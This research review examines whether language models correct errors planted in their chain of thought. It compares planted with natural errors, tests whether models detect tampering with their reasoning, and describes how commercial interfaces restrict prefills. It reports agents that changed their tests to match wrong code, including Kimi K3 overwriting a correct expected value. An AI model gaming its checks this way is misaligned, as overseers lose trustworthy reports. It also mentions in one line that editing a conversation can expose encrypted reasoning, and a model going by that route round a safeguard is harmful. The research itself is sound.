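The scores before training are also surprisingly low. Von Recum and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B recovered from an early wrong step 82% of the time, even on harder problems. The longer altered passages may explain part of the difference, and so may a limit on response length. Li and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens in training. If the same limit applied in the test, the untrained models may often have run out of tokens before they could recover, and part of the gain would come from learning to write shorter responses.

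The intact part of the opening may also have helped. After training, the two smallest models scored 79% and 80% on the full set of problems when they continued from an altered opening, but 70% and 72% when they started from scratch.

In *DenoiseRL*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to continue from a weaker model's wrong openings and tested it on ordinary problems. It averaged 42.2% across five benchmarks, compared with 39.6% after standard reinforcement learning and 36.6% after training on correct openings. So training the model to continue from text it didn't write was not enough to produce the gain. But training on openings made of random tokens led to 40.5%, about the same as training on the model's own earlier mistakes (40.7%), so some of the benefit may not depend on wrong reasoning.

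Training without reinforcement learning has had mixed results. Tsui's fine-tuning on correction traces made models recover from errors more often, but *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that training on artificial errors did not teach models to correct themselves.

### Correction during pre-training

Models can correct some planted errors before anyone trains them to check their work. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, Shah, Rushton and colleagues (2025) tested 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The checkpoints are copies of the models that were saved at different points in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text.

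All the checkpoints received the same altered solutions, followed by "Wait,". For the grade-school problems, another model rewrote each correct solution as a computer program, introduced an error and turned the program back into prose. The model changed a starting quantity, altered or removed the first or last calculation, or added an unnecessary step near the beginning or end. The researchers discarded any solution whose final answer had not changed. They prepared similar tests in programming, logic and general knowledge.

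Correction appeared at the earliest checkpoint tested. After 38 billion tokens, about 1% of its pre-training, the 7-billion-parameter model responded to one altered solution with "Wait, 42.6 is not a whole number" and began again. On five of the six datasets, every checkpoint reached the right answer at least once. This is an easy standard to meet, because a single lucky answer would count and one of these datasets contained 9,070 altered solutions.

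On that dataset, the rate of stated corrections rose with the logarithm of the computing power used in training (a correlation of 0.86), while silent recoveries showed no trend (0.01). The classifier missed 29% of stated corrections, so some recoveries counted as silent were actually stated. The models also got better at mathematics, which could raise the number of successful corrections even if their checking did not improve.

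The models' own errors show more clearly that checking language increased faster than correction. On the same grade-school problems, computing power had a correlation of 0.75 with how often models wrote that something was wrong, but only 0.26 with how often they reached the right answer. The researchers had kept only problems that every checkpoint of the same size got wrong, so accuracy was low partly because of how they chose the problems.

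When the researchers ended the altered text with "Wait, I made a mistake", the models recovered much more often. But this test, like Tsui's tests of "Wait", included no correct solutions, so it doesn't measure how often adding the sentence would make a model abandon a right answer.

### Rewarding only the final answer

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* examines whether the usual reward for right final answers makes a model's answers depend more on its written reasoning. The researchers planted no errors. They cut the chain of thought after each token, made the model answer at once, and compared the probability of its answer with the probability after the whole chain:

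causal importance = average over *k* of *D*(*p*ₖ, *p*_T)

Here *p*ₖ is the probability after the first *k* tokens, *p*_T is the probability after all *T* tokens, and *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as the difference between them increases. A score near zero usually means the model had effectively chosen its answer before it began to reason.

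The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle. The causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. It rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Where the reasoning had little influence after training and was too vague for another model to follow, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well.

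On eight puzzles with causal importance scores close to zero, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 64 examples of reasoning from a stronger model. The score then reached about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the examples. Adding the score to the reward also raised it and left accuracy about the same. But a high score shows only that the model's answer depends on its written reasoning, not that the model would notice a mistake in that reasoning.

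Training that makes a model's final answer depend less on its written reasoning could produce more silent recoveries, in which the model answers correctly without mentioning the planted error. A test that scores only final answers before and after training would then show an improvement even if the written checks had become less useful.

### Did anyone count false alarms?

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) come closest to a test with correct openings in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*. They took 2,147 problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B almost always solved and collected one of its rare wrong attempts at each. They then trained the model to continue from the beginnings of these attempts, cutting each one where the model recovered about half the time.

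After training, the model lost less accuracy when given part of a wrong solution, but it also gained less from part of a correct one than models with other training did. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a mild tendency to depart from correct reasoning, which would include false alarms, but they did not count the correct steps that the model rejected. The smaller gain could also be partly because a model that already solves more problems has less to gain from help.

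In *S²R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured both how well models detect wrong answers and how often they change right answers to wrong ones, but they used the models' own answers instead of planted errors. They trained models to alternate between solving a problem and verifying the solution, first on examples and then with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on both measures. This is good evidence of better checking, because a model that had only become more likely to judge any answer wrong would probably have changed more right answers too.

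They also found that the method of checking affects the balance between catching errors and rejecting right answers. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B checked its answers by solving the problem again, it accepted 91% of its right first answers and caught 57% of its wrong ones. When it checked without solving the problem again, it caught more of the wrong answers (68%) but accepted fewer of the right ones (83%), which roughly doubled the false alarms.

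The comparisons with planted errors show that training can greatly increase recovery, and the results of Chen and colleagues suggest that this doesn't require longer responses. But none of the comparisons reports how often the models object to correct steps, so we can't tell whether they also became better at recognising those steps. The researchers could test this by running the same openings without the planted mistakes and counting the objections.

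## Do results on planted errors carry over to a model's own mistakes?

Recovery rates on planted errors can greatly overstate how often a model corrects its own mistakes. Li and colleagues trained a small model that recovered from 96% of planted errors but corrected only 6% of its own wrong answers. Tsui's models corrected at most 11% of their own errors, even when those errors appeared in the user's message. Phan and colleagues report recovery from fewer than 2% of natural errors.

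One explanation is that whatever causes a model's own error often misleads its check as well. Another is that models make many of their errors on problems they can't solve, where even a careful check would fail. Evidence supports both explanations, but few experiments can distinguish between them.

### When the check repeats the mistake

If an experimenter writes "3 × 4 = 14" in the problem about Mia's pens, a model that redoes the multiplication gets 12, which doesn't match. But if the model misreads the problem and assumes that the three boxes hold 4 pens altogether, it answers 6 + 4 = 10, and its check, "10 − 4 = 6, yes", relies on the same misreading. Planted errors rarely come from a misreading the model shares, because experimenters usually choose a problem the model has solved and insert a mistake it didn't make.

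*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) describes a real mistake by an AI model. AI agents wrote programs for finite element analysis, in which engineers divide a structure into small pieces to calculate how it behaves. In one task, the model Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter and used the same interpretation to work out the correct answers for its tests. The program passed the model's own tests but failed four of the five independent ones.

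*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models accept their own errors more readily than other models' errors. Six open-weight models answered questions about medical images. Each then judged wrong answers from all six in a fresh context, without being told which model had written them. The researchers adjusted for how readily each model accepts answers in general and how convincing its errors are. The odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. For a model that accepts half of other models' errors, that would mean accepting between 70% and 90% of its own.

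When the researchers hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again, it gave the same or a compatible answer 79% of the time. Some of these matches could be chance, especially on questions with few possible wrong answers. Still, checking the answers by solving the problems again would have missed most of these errors.

In the comparison between models, a model's own wrong answers all come from questions it got wrong, while another model's wrong answers include some to questions the first model can answer. The first model can easily reject those because it can produce the right answer. The adjustments don't remove this difference, so the odds reflect lack of knowledge as well as any shared cause.

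*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in text. Across nine benchmarks, models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or models in the same family. In a subset of 12 models, a checker accepted more wrong answers the more its own solutions resembled the solver's, even when the two came from different families.

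But a model's own errors aren't always the hardest for it to find. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own and each other's solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Gemini caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in the other two models', but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so those errors may have been hard for any model to spot. All three models, including Claude, found errors in Claude's solutions easiest to catch.

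### Training on realistic planted errors

The most direct comparison of planted and natural errors comes from *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, by Wu, Kapur, Sahai and Russell. They tested whether training on planted errors could teach a model to correct itself without reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku.

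For each task, the researchers trained one version of the model on correct solutions only. For the other version, they planted one to four errors in 20% of the solutions and followed each error with the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They left the wrong steps out of the training objective so that the model would learn to correct them without learning to write them.

They also tried to make the planted errors realistic by studying the mistakes that fine-tuned models made in multiplication and imitating them: missing carries, changing digits and adding small amounts to results. To test this, they collected 100 real multiplication errors from each model and generated 10,000 planted errors for the same step. Between 95% and 99% of the real errors exactly matched a planted one.

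The researchers then cut solutions just after the first error and had the version trained on corrections continue from there. They counted an error as recognised if the model's next step was to announce a mistake, and as corrected if the step after that was right.

| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
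| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Recognition fell drastically in every case except Qwen2.5 on multiplication, and even there the model corrected only 40% of errors, down from 99%. When it failed to correct an error, it repeated the wrong step a quarter of the time. Training on planted errors also did little for accuracy on ordinary problems. It added less than 5 percentage points in multiplication, and in Sudoku it added about 10 points for two of the models and nothing for Gemma.

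The model probably misses natural errors, even though their exact form was so common in training, because of where they occur. The researchers planted errors at random steps, most of which the model could do correctly, so the planted value would differ from the one the model would calculate. Natural errors occur at steps where the model tends to go wrong. If it would calculate the same wrong value again, there is no discrepancy to detect. This explanation fits the repeated wrong steps and the finding that sampling the continuations more randomly made little difference to correction.

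This evidence has some problems. Wu and colleagues checked whether planted errors matched real ones for multiplication but not for Sudoku, where the fall was largest and the real errors may have been of unfamiliar kinds. The natural errors also came from the version of the model trained on correct solutions, not the version being tested. Both versions were very small, and the tested one had learned only one fixed phrase for two toy tasks. A reasoning model with a broader habit of checking might do better on natural errors.

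The exception also suggests that a model's ability at the task matters. Recognition held up best after Qwen2.5 was trained on correct solutions. It then got 92% of the multiplications right, so its natural errors were occasional slips in a task it could do.

Unrealistic errors may not be the whole problem, because training on real errors, at least those of another model, didn't help models correct their own. *First Try Matters* fine-tuned two models on Qwen3-8B's solutions and varied how many of those solutions included a wrong answer that Qwen3-8B had gone on to correct. Whether none or all of them did, the trained models followed a wrong answer with a right one only 4% to 6% of the time.

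Luo and colleagues tested whether training works better when it uses the model's own work. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on a stronger model's demonstrations of how to check and repair a first solution. After training on demonstrations that began with its own solutions, Qwen3.5-9B completed 33% of the test tasks, compared with 29% when the stronger model had written the first solutions. The difference fits the idea that a model learns most from its own errors. However, both figures are averages over only three runs, and some of the first solutions were already correct.

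### What models catch in their own work

*Hard2Verify* cites a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, as evidence that models struggled to correct their own mistakes in hard reasoning tasks. Those models are now out of date, and current ones check their work far more often.

The ten terminal agents that Luo and colleagues studied checked 99.5% of their first complete solutions, although their basic instructions didn't tell them to. The checks detected 61% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired 49% of those. An agent's check has an advantage over a check in a chain of thought because it can draw on evidence that the model did not write. For example, one agent applied a rule in the wrong direction while completing a formal proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n*. The proof-checking program, which did not rely on the agent's understanding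 of the rule, rejected the result and identified the line, and the agent then fixed it.

"Detected" has a particular meaning in this study. Language models acting as judges counted an error as detected if the output of the first round of checks showed it, even if the agent at first overlooked it. In that respect, 61% overstates how much the agents noticed. But it also leaves out errors they fixed later. In every 100 runs of GPT-5.5, about 51 first solutions were wrong. The first round of checks exposed about 25 of these errors, and the agent repaired 19. Yet the number of right solutions rose by 29, so GPT-5.5 must also have fixed about ten errors that the first round hadn't exposed. (Some of these may have been unfinished solutions that the judges marked as complete too early.)

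Checks in a chain of thought accomplish less. *First Try Matters* examined 3,427 solutions by each of eight reasoning models. Most first answers were already right, so the high share of reflections that kept the existing answer is weak evidence of how well models catch errors. The models' first and final accuracy is more useful:

net share of wrong first answers repaired = (final accuracy − first accuracy) ÷ (100% − first accuracy)

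By this measure, the eight models repaired between 7% and 19% of their wrong first answers on average. This is a net figure because reflection also turned some right answers into wrong ones. It excludes any errors the models corrected before giving a first answer.

Hamdi and colleagues examined why agents had submitted wrong code for the finite element programs after testing it. They used language models to classify the problems with the agents' own checks in all 249 submissions that failed the independent evaluation, which came from six models. A submission could have several problems. In 71 submissions (28.5%), the tests shared an error or an unvalidated assumption with the code, as in the Kimi K3 example. More often, the tests left out relevant conditions (73%) or checked only general properties, such as whether a matrix was symmetric (70%).

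So a shared cause was a fairly common reason for failure, but not the main one. The researchers analysed only failed submissions, which leaves out any errors that the agents caught and fixed before a successful submission, so the 28.5% isn't the share of errors that such tests miss. The failures were also hard to classify. The three judges assigned identical labels in only 104 of the 249 cases, and a fourth model decided the rest.

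In 30 cases, a test revealed a discrepancy, but the agent explained it away or changed the test. Kimi K3 once replaced a correct expected value with a calculation that reproduced its own wrong result. So an error can remain after a check exposes it, if the model gives more weight to its original answer than to the check.

The researchers also had one model write the code and a different model write tests from the task description without seeing the code. Of 170 such runs with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, only 16 ended in a wrong submission. This is consistent with separate models sharing fewer mistakes. But in the researchers' other tests of these two models, neither could run or revise its code, so part of the improvement may come from the extra attempts.

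### Missed errors or problems that are too hard?

Low rates on natural errors don't necessarily mean that models check badly, because a model that can't do a step may also be unable to see that the step is wrong. If *s* is the share of errors that the model has the ability to correct, and *c* is the share of those that it does correct, then

correction rate = *s* × *c*.

A correction rate of 6% could mean that a model can correct all its errors but rarely does, or that it can correct only 6% of them and always does. When experimenters plant errors in problems the model has already solved, the share of errors it can correct (*s*) stays close to 1, so the results mainly measure how often it corrects the errors it can (*c*).

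A second kind of selection occurs because the errors left in a finished solution are those that earlier checks missed. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes, 80 easy to catch and 20 hard, and its checks catch 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. The first round catches 74 and leaves 8 easy and 18 hard mistakes. An equally good second round catches only 9 of those 26, or 35%, because most of them are hard.

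Results from Lu and colleagues suggest that a model may do poorly at checking finished work partly because it already checked while solving the problem. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models they tested gained almost nothing from checking their own finished solutions. These models had already written phrases like "let me check" in 96% and 73% of their solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, which gained more. This is only a correlation, and the researchers counted phrases, not checks that worked.

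The terminal agents show a similar pattern.

| Agent | First solutions right | Wrong solutions detected | Detected errors repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 24% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21% | 66% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 49% | 68% |
| Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 75% |

The weakest agent has the highest detection rate, but it is probably not the best checker. Its errors likely include crude failures that almost any test would expose, while the stronger agents avoid those and are left with subtler errors. In a more controlled study, *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions and also found that errors by strong models were harder to detect than errors by weak ones.

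The results of *First Try Matters* also differ greatly between AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and MATH-500, a benchmark that is easy for current models. The table shows the accuracy of the first and final answers.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Net share repaired | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Net share repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% → 82.1% | 2% | 89.6% → 90.0% | 4% |
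| AIME 2025 | 67.9% → 70.8% | 9% | 85.8% → 86.2% | 3% |
| OlympiadBench | 72.7% → 80.3% | 28% | 78.4% → 82.6% | 19% |
| MATH-500 | 92.2% → 97.4% | 67% | 95.2% → 98.4% | 67% |

Both models appeared to repair two thirds of their wrong first answers on easy problems and very few on hard ones. This suggests that inability explains much of the low average, but formatting may account for part of the contrast. AIME answers are whole numbers, while the other two benchmarks include answers such as fractions and formulas, which an automatic grader may accept in one form and reject in another. Human reviewers also rejected about 6% of the answers that the researchers' program had extracted. On MATH-500, only 5% to 8% of the two models' first answers counted as wrong, so extraction errors could make up a large part of them. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong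 answers by checking them afterwards, and all five changes were to the formatting.

The same paper also has evidence that inability doesn't fully explain why models leave their errors uncorrected. The researchers took 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer, and removed the text after that answer. They then used instructions and examples to make the model consider what had caused the error, what else it could have done and how to change its approach. The model then reached the right answer in 43 of the cases.

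However, the request revealed that the answer was wrong. The researchers didn't report how the request affected right answers, or how often the models would have succeeded by just trying again. Jin and colleagues measured how a more specific check affected both wrong and right answers. They had a model identify a visible feature that would distinguish its answer from a rival one, then look for that feature without seeing either answer. This led it to withdraw 24% of the wrong answers it had accepted, but also 12% of the right ones.

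### A fairer comparison

To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to compare planted and natural errors that the model is equally able to correct. Problem difficulty is the obvious thing to match, but it isn't enough. Zhou and colleagues found that models recognised right answers more often on easier problems, but their detection of wrong answers showed no consistent relationship with difficulty. The errors themselves have to be comparable. One possible design has five steps:

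1. Have the model solve each problem many times, and keep the problems that it gets right in about half of its attempts.
2. Find the first wrong step in each attempt and cut the text just after it. Include attempts in which the model later corrected the error, so that the sample isn't limited to errors that survived.
3. Take a correct attempt at the same problem, plant an error of the same kind at a similar point, and cut the text there too.
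4. Give the model each affected step as a separate question, such as a single addition, and pair natural and planted errors on which it does equally well.
5. Let the model continue from every cut, and from untouched correct attempts to measure false alarms.

If the model corrected planted and natural errors equally often, the low correction rates on natural errors would mostly come from hard problems and earlier checks. Results on planted errors would then be a reasonable guide to which errors a model can correct. If the model still corrected fewer natural errors, something about having made the error would be interfering with the check.

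To find out why a model misses its own errors, the experimenter could return to the point just before each error and have the model write the step again. If the model can do an addition as a separate question but keeps getting it wrong in the middle of its own solution, the earlier text is leading it into the mistake, and a check that relies on that text will probably fail too. Testing the model on other models' natural errors on the same problems would show whether it has difficulty with natural errors generally or only with its own.

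An experiment comparing planted errors with a model's own would need roughly 390 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between correction rates of 40% and 50%. Tsui's tests of models' own errors had between 76 and 274. Arithmetic would be the easiest subject to start with, because a program can find the first wrong step. In most other subjects, people would have to find it by hand.

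## Can models tell that planted text is not theirs?

Open-weight reasoning models are poor at telling whether someone has edited their reasoning, even when warned of possible edits. They mainly notice text unrelated to the problem. A planted step is often unlike the model's own writing as well as wrong, so a "Wait" after it doesn't necessarily mean that the model detected the mistake.

Suppose a model is solving the problem about Mia's pens in short notes such as "ok, 3 boxes, 4 each", and the experimenter inserts "The boxes therefore contain a total of 3 × 4 = 14 pens." The model writes "Wait", recalculates and gets 12. It might have been just as likely to write "Wait" if the formal sentence had given the correct answer, and von Recum and colleagues did find that models expressed somewhat more doubt after correct steps written by another model. A model's own mistakes come in its own wording,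 so a check triggered by unfamiliar wording would miss them.

### Asking models whether someone changed their reasoning

In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four large open-weight models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. They prefilled each model's reasoning with a chain of thought, which they had edited in half of the cases, and warned the model that somebody might have modified it. In one condition, the chain was complete and the model only had to judge whether it had been modified. In the other, the model received the first half, finished the reasoning, and then gave both an answer and a judgment about modification. In a separate test, the researchers told the model what kind of edit the chain contained and asked where it was.

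| Edit | Could models tell that there was an edit? | Could they find it? (MMLU-Pro) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insert an irrelevant sentence | More often than for other edits | 42.5% to 89.5% |
| Delete one step | Not asked | Low single digits |
| Delete the second half | Mostly near chance | Not asked |
| Paraphrase one step | Not asked | Low single digits |
| Paraphrase the whole text supplied | Near chance, often below | Not asked |
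| Replace it with another model's reasoning on the same problem | Mostly near chance | Not asked |

Guessing would score 50% in the middle column. The researchers used about 200 problems each from GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), so a score had to reach about 57% to differ significantly from guessing. Most scores for a missing second half were below that. Accuracy tended to be higher on AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), but with only 30 problems, even 65% could easily be luck.

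Accuracy also doesn't show which kinds of errors the models made. A model could score 60% by flagging 60% of edited chains and 40% of untouched ones, or by flagging 20% of edited chains and no untouched ones. The second model's flags would be far more trustworthy.

Without the warning, the models did not comment when half of the text was missing or when the reasoning came from a different model. The researchers conclude that models don't flag such changes on their own.

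The scores for finding an edit have a different chance level, since a random guess in a chain of 50 steps would be right 2% of the time. Scores in the low single digits may therefore be no better than guessing. The high scores came from an easy case, because the inserted sentence was always the same statement about the Amazon rainforest. GPT-OSS-120B still found it less than half the time, even though it had been told that the chain contained an inserted step.

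A few successes show what clues a model can use. Kimi located a deleted step because the reasoning went through options A to I and skipped H. It located a paraphrase because the sentence for every other option began "This means", while the rewritten one began "Option D suggests". Such clues depend on the surrounding text being very regular.

### Are models better with their own reasoning?

Napa and colleagues also had each model judge chains that other models had written. On MMLU-Pro, no model did significantly better on its own chains, and two scored higher on the others'. The researchers take this as strong evidence that models detect edits through a general ability to spot oddities rather than through knowledge of their own style.

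The comparison is less decisive than it seems because, with 200 problems per condition, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 14 percentage points or more. It also used just two edits, the missing second half and the Amazon sentence. A model can notice either one without being familiar with its own style. For example, a sentence about rainforests is out of place in anyone's solution to an econometrics problem.

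Replacing the whole chain is a better test of whether a model knows its own style, and accuracy on it was mostly near chance. Some of the successes didn't involve style either. Qwen found real inconsistencies in the text and concluded that someone had modified it. In one case, the substituted reasoning had mixed up the labels of the answer options, perhaps because the other model had seen the options in a different order. In another, the reasoning supported option D but named option C.

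GPT-OSS-120B wrote all the paraphrases, including those of its own chains, so the new wording wasn't foreign to that model.

### Noticing an edit and noticing a mistake

Most of these edits introduced no errors. A faithful paraphrase is as correct as the original, deleting a step adds no false statement, and the sentence about the Amazon is true. A model that misses all of them could still catch "3 × 4 = 14", because it can check the arithmetic without knowing who wrote the line. A model could also report the Amazon sentence and then build on a false multiplication two lines later. The near-chance scores therefore don't contradict the high recovery rates that von Recum and colleagues found.

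The edit most like a planted error came from a follow-up experiment. Napa and colleagues replaced the Amazon sentence with one that was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the reasoning. Detection accuracy fell well below 50% in every model. So the models had mostly been responding to the change of subject, which a typical planted error lacks. (A model that never reported an edit would still score about 50%, so something besides missed edits must have lowered the scores. Malformed replies counted as wrong are one possibility, but the researchers don't explain it.)

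This makes it unlikely that the models in planted-error tests usually identify the planted step as an insertion, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The style of the preceding text affects a model's next word even if the model can't answer questions about that style. Paraphrasing lowered both doubt and accuracy in von Recum and colleagues' experiments, yet the models Napa and colleagues tested could hardly detect paraphrasing. Unfamiliar wording could similarly make a model more likely to write "Wait", even if the model can't report an edit.

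### Other tests of recognition

An earlier informal study by Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues, *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering* (2025), had similar results. They edited the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on MATH-500 problems. As Napa and colleagues summarise it, the models rarely flagged the edits, but were more likely to notice those that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision. If that holds more widely, models would recognise a planted error that changes the result as an edit more easily than they would a harmless paraphrase. It would then be hard to tell from a model's words alone whether it had objected to the edit itself or to its effect on the result.

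Models do better with stories. In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues had one model write a story, had the same model or a different one change part of it, and asked the first model which part had changed. Across six frontier models and 36,000 stories, the models located the change more often than chance. Success varied greatly with the pair of models, and one model could be good at spotting another's changes without the reverse being true. Changes were harder to locate in longer stories and near the beginning or end.

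Stories probably leave more room for personal style than calculations do, and the models had been told there was a change to find. The variation between pairs is the more useful result for planted-error tests. If the same model writes the planted steps for every test, some of the tested models may detect its style more easily than others, and a ranking by recovery rate would partly reflect that difference.

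Napa and colleagues suspect that commercial frontier models, which they could not test, are the best at detecting edits. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues report in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that some frontier models sometimes recognise altered earlier messages.

### What commercial interfaces allow

To plant an error in a chain of thought, an experimenter has to insert text into the model's reasoning and read how it continues. Two leading developers currently prevent outsiders from doing this with their reasoning models.

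The simpler restriction is on reading a model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but the newest models return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, written for GPT-5.5, also says that developers can get summaries but not the reasoning itself. A summary is a poor basis for scoring a planted-error test because, if it leaves out "wait, 3 × 4 is 12", a stated correction looks like a silent recovery.

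Anthropic has also restricted prefills. According to its older documentation, developers could use them only when extended thinking was off, so an experimenter could plant an error in Claude's visible answer but not in its hidden reasoning. Many newer models don't accept prefills at all, and Anthropic's *Create a Message* explains that they reject any request that ends in a partial answer. Release notes from the software vendor Agno, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), date the change to Claude 4.6.

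Both companies let developers send earlier reasoning back to the model in encrypted form so that it can continue a long task, but developers can't use this to plant text in the reasoning. When Anthropic's interface returns a reasoning block without its text, the server ignores anything a developer writes in its place.

The text around the reasoning is becoming harder to change too. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check that returns an error if a developer has altered the instructions, tools or messages that came before a block of reasoning. An experimenter therefore can't let Claude reason about three boxes of pens, change the question to four boxes, and send the old reasoning back to see whether Claude notices. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 and, on four other recent models, to accounts created since August 31, 2026. Developers can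 have the affected reasoning removed instead of getting an error, but the test requires the model to see that reasoning.

Anthropic says the reason is distillation, in which others train their own models on Claude's reasoning without permission. A user could get Claude to print the contents of an encrypted block by editing the conversation that came before it.

An experimenter can still paste a flawed solution into a message and ask Claude to check it, or write a complete earlier answer in Claude's role and ask about it in a new turn. That is why leading commercial models appear in studies of whether models find errors when asked, but are nearly absent from studies of whether they recover from errors in unfinished reasoning. The companies can plant errors in unfinished reasoning themselves, as Anthropic's researchers did in 2023 to measure faithfulness.

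These restrictions don't apply to open-weight models, but technical problems can still arise. Napa and colleagues accessed theirs through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosting companies. Some of those companies dropped or merged system instructions placed after a prefilled turn, so they moved the instructions into the user's message. An experimenter who runs the model directly can see exactly what text it receives.

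### Separating the mistake from the foreign text

The most direct control is a correct step by the same author as the wrong one. Ideally, the experimenter also has both steps in the model's own wording. Suppose a model writes "Wait" at these rates (the figures are invented):

| Planted step | Model's own wording | Another model's wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 5% | 20% |
| Wrong | 35% | 60% |

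A test that used only wrong steps written by another model would give a rate of 60%. A third of those reactions would have occurred without any mistake, and subtracting the 20% rate for correct steps leaves an effect of 40 percentage points. In the model's own wording, the mistake adds only 30 points. The other model's wording therefore both causes objections to correct steps and makes the mistake easier to catch. Subtracting the rate for correct steps removes only the first effect, so the column for the model's own wording is worth the extra work.

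The correct and wrong steps also have to be equally relevant to the problem. The sharp drop when Napa and colleagues replaced the Amazon sentence with a relevant one shows how much relevance can matter. If only the wrong steps are off topic, a difference between them and the correct steps may come from the change of subject.

An experimenter can easily plant an arithmetic error in the model's own wording by changing "3 × 4 = 12" to "3 × 4 = 14" and leaving the rest of the sentence alone. A misreading or a bad plan needs new sentences, which Li and colleagues had the model under training write in the style of the original reasoning. An experimenter could check the match by mixing rewritten but correct steps with untouched ones and asking the model which are which. It would be reassuring if the model couldn't distinguish them, but not enough, since a model can react to differences it can't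 report. A better check would compare how often the model writes "Wait" after rewritten steps and after untouched ones.

Another option is to sample the error from the model itself. Starting from a correct partial solution, the experimenter has the model write the next step many times and keeps a wrong version. The objection about foreign text no longer applies, because the earlier text is unchanged and nobody else has written any of the solution. However, the model may repeat the mistake when it checks the step, as it can with any of its own errors. Rare errors also take many samples to find, an average of 200 if the model gets the step wrong once in 200 attempts.

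Such a rare step may still be unusual text for the model that wrote it, and the model could be writing "Wait" in response to that rather than to the error. A suitable comparison would be an equally improbable but correct step from the same set of samples.
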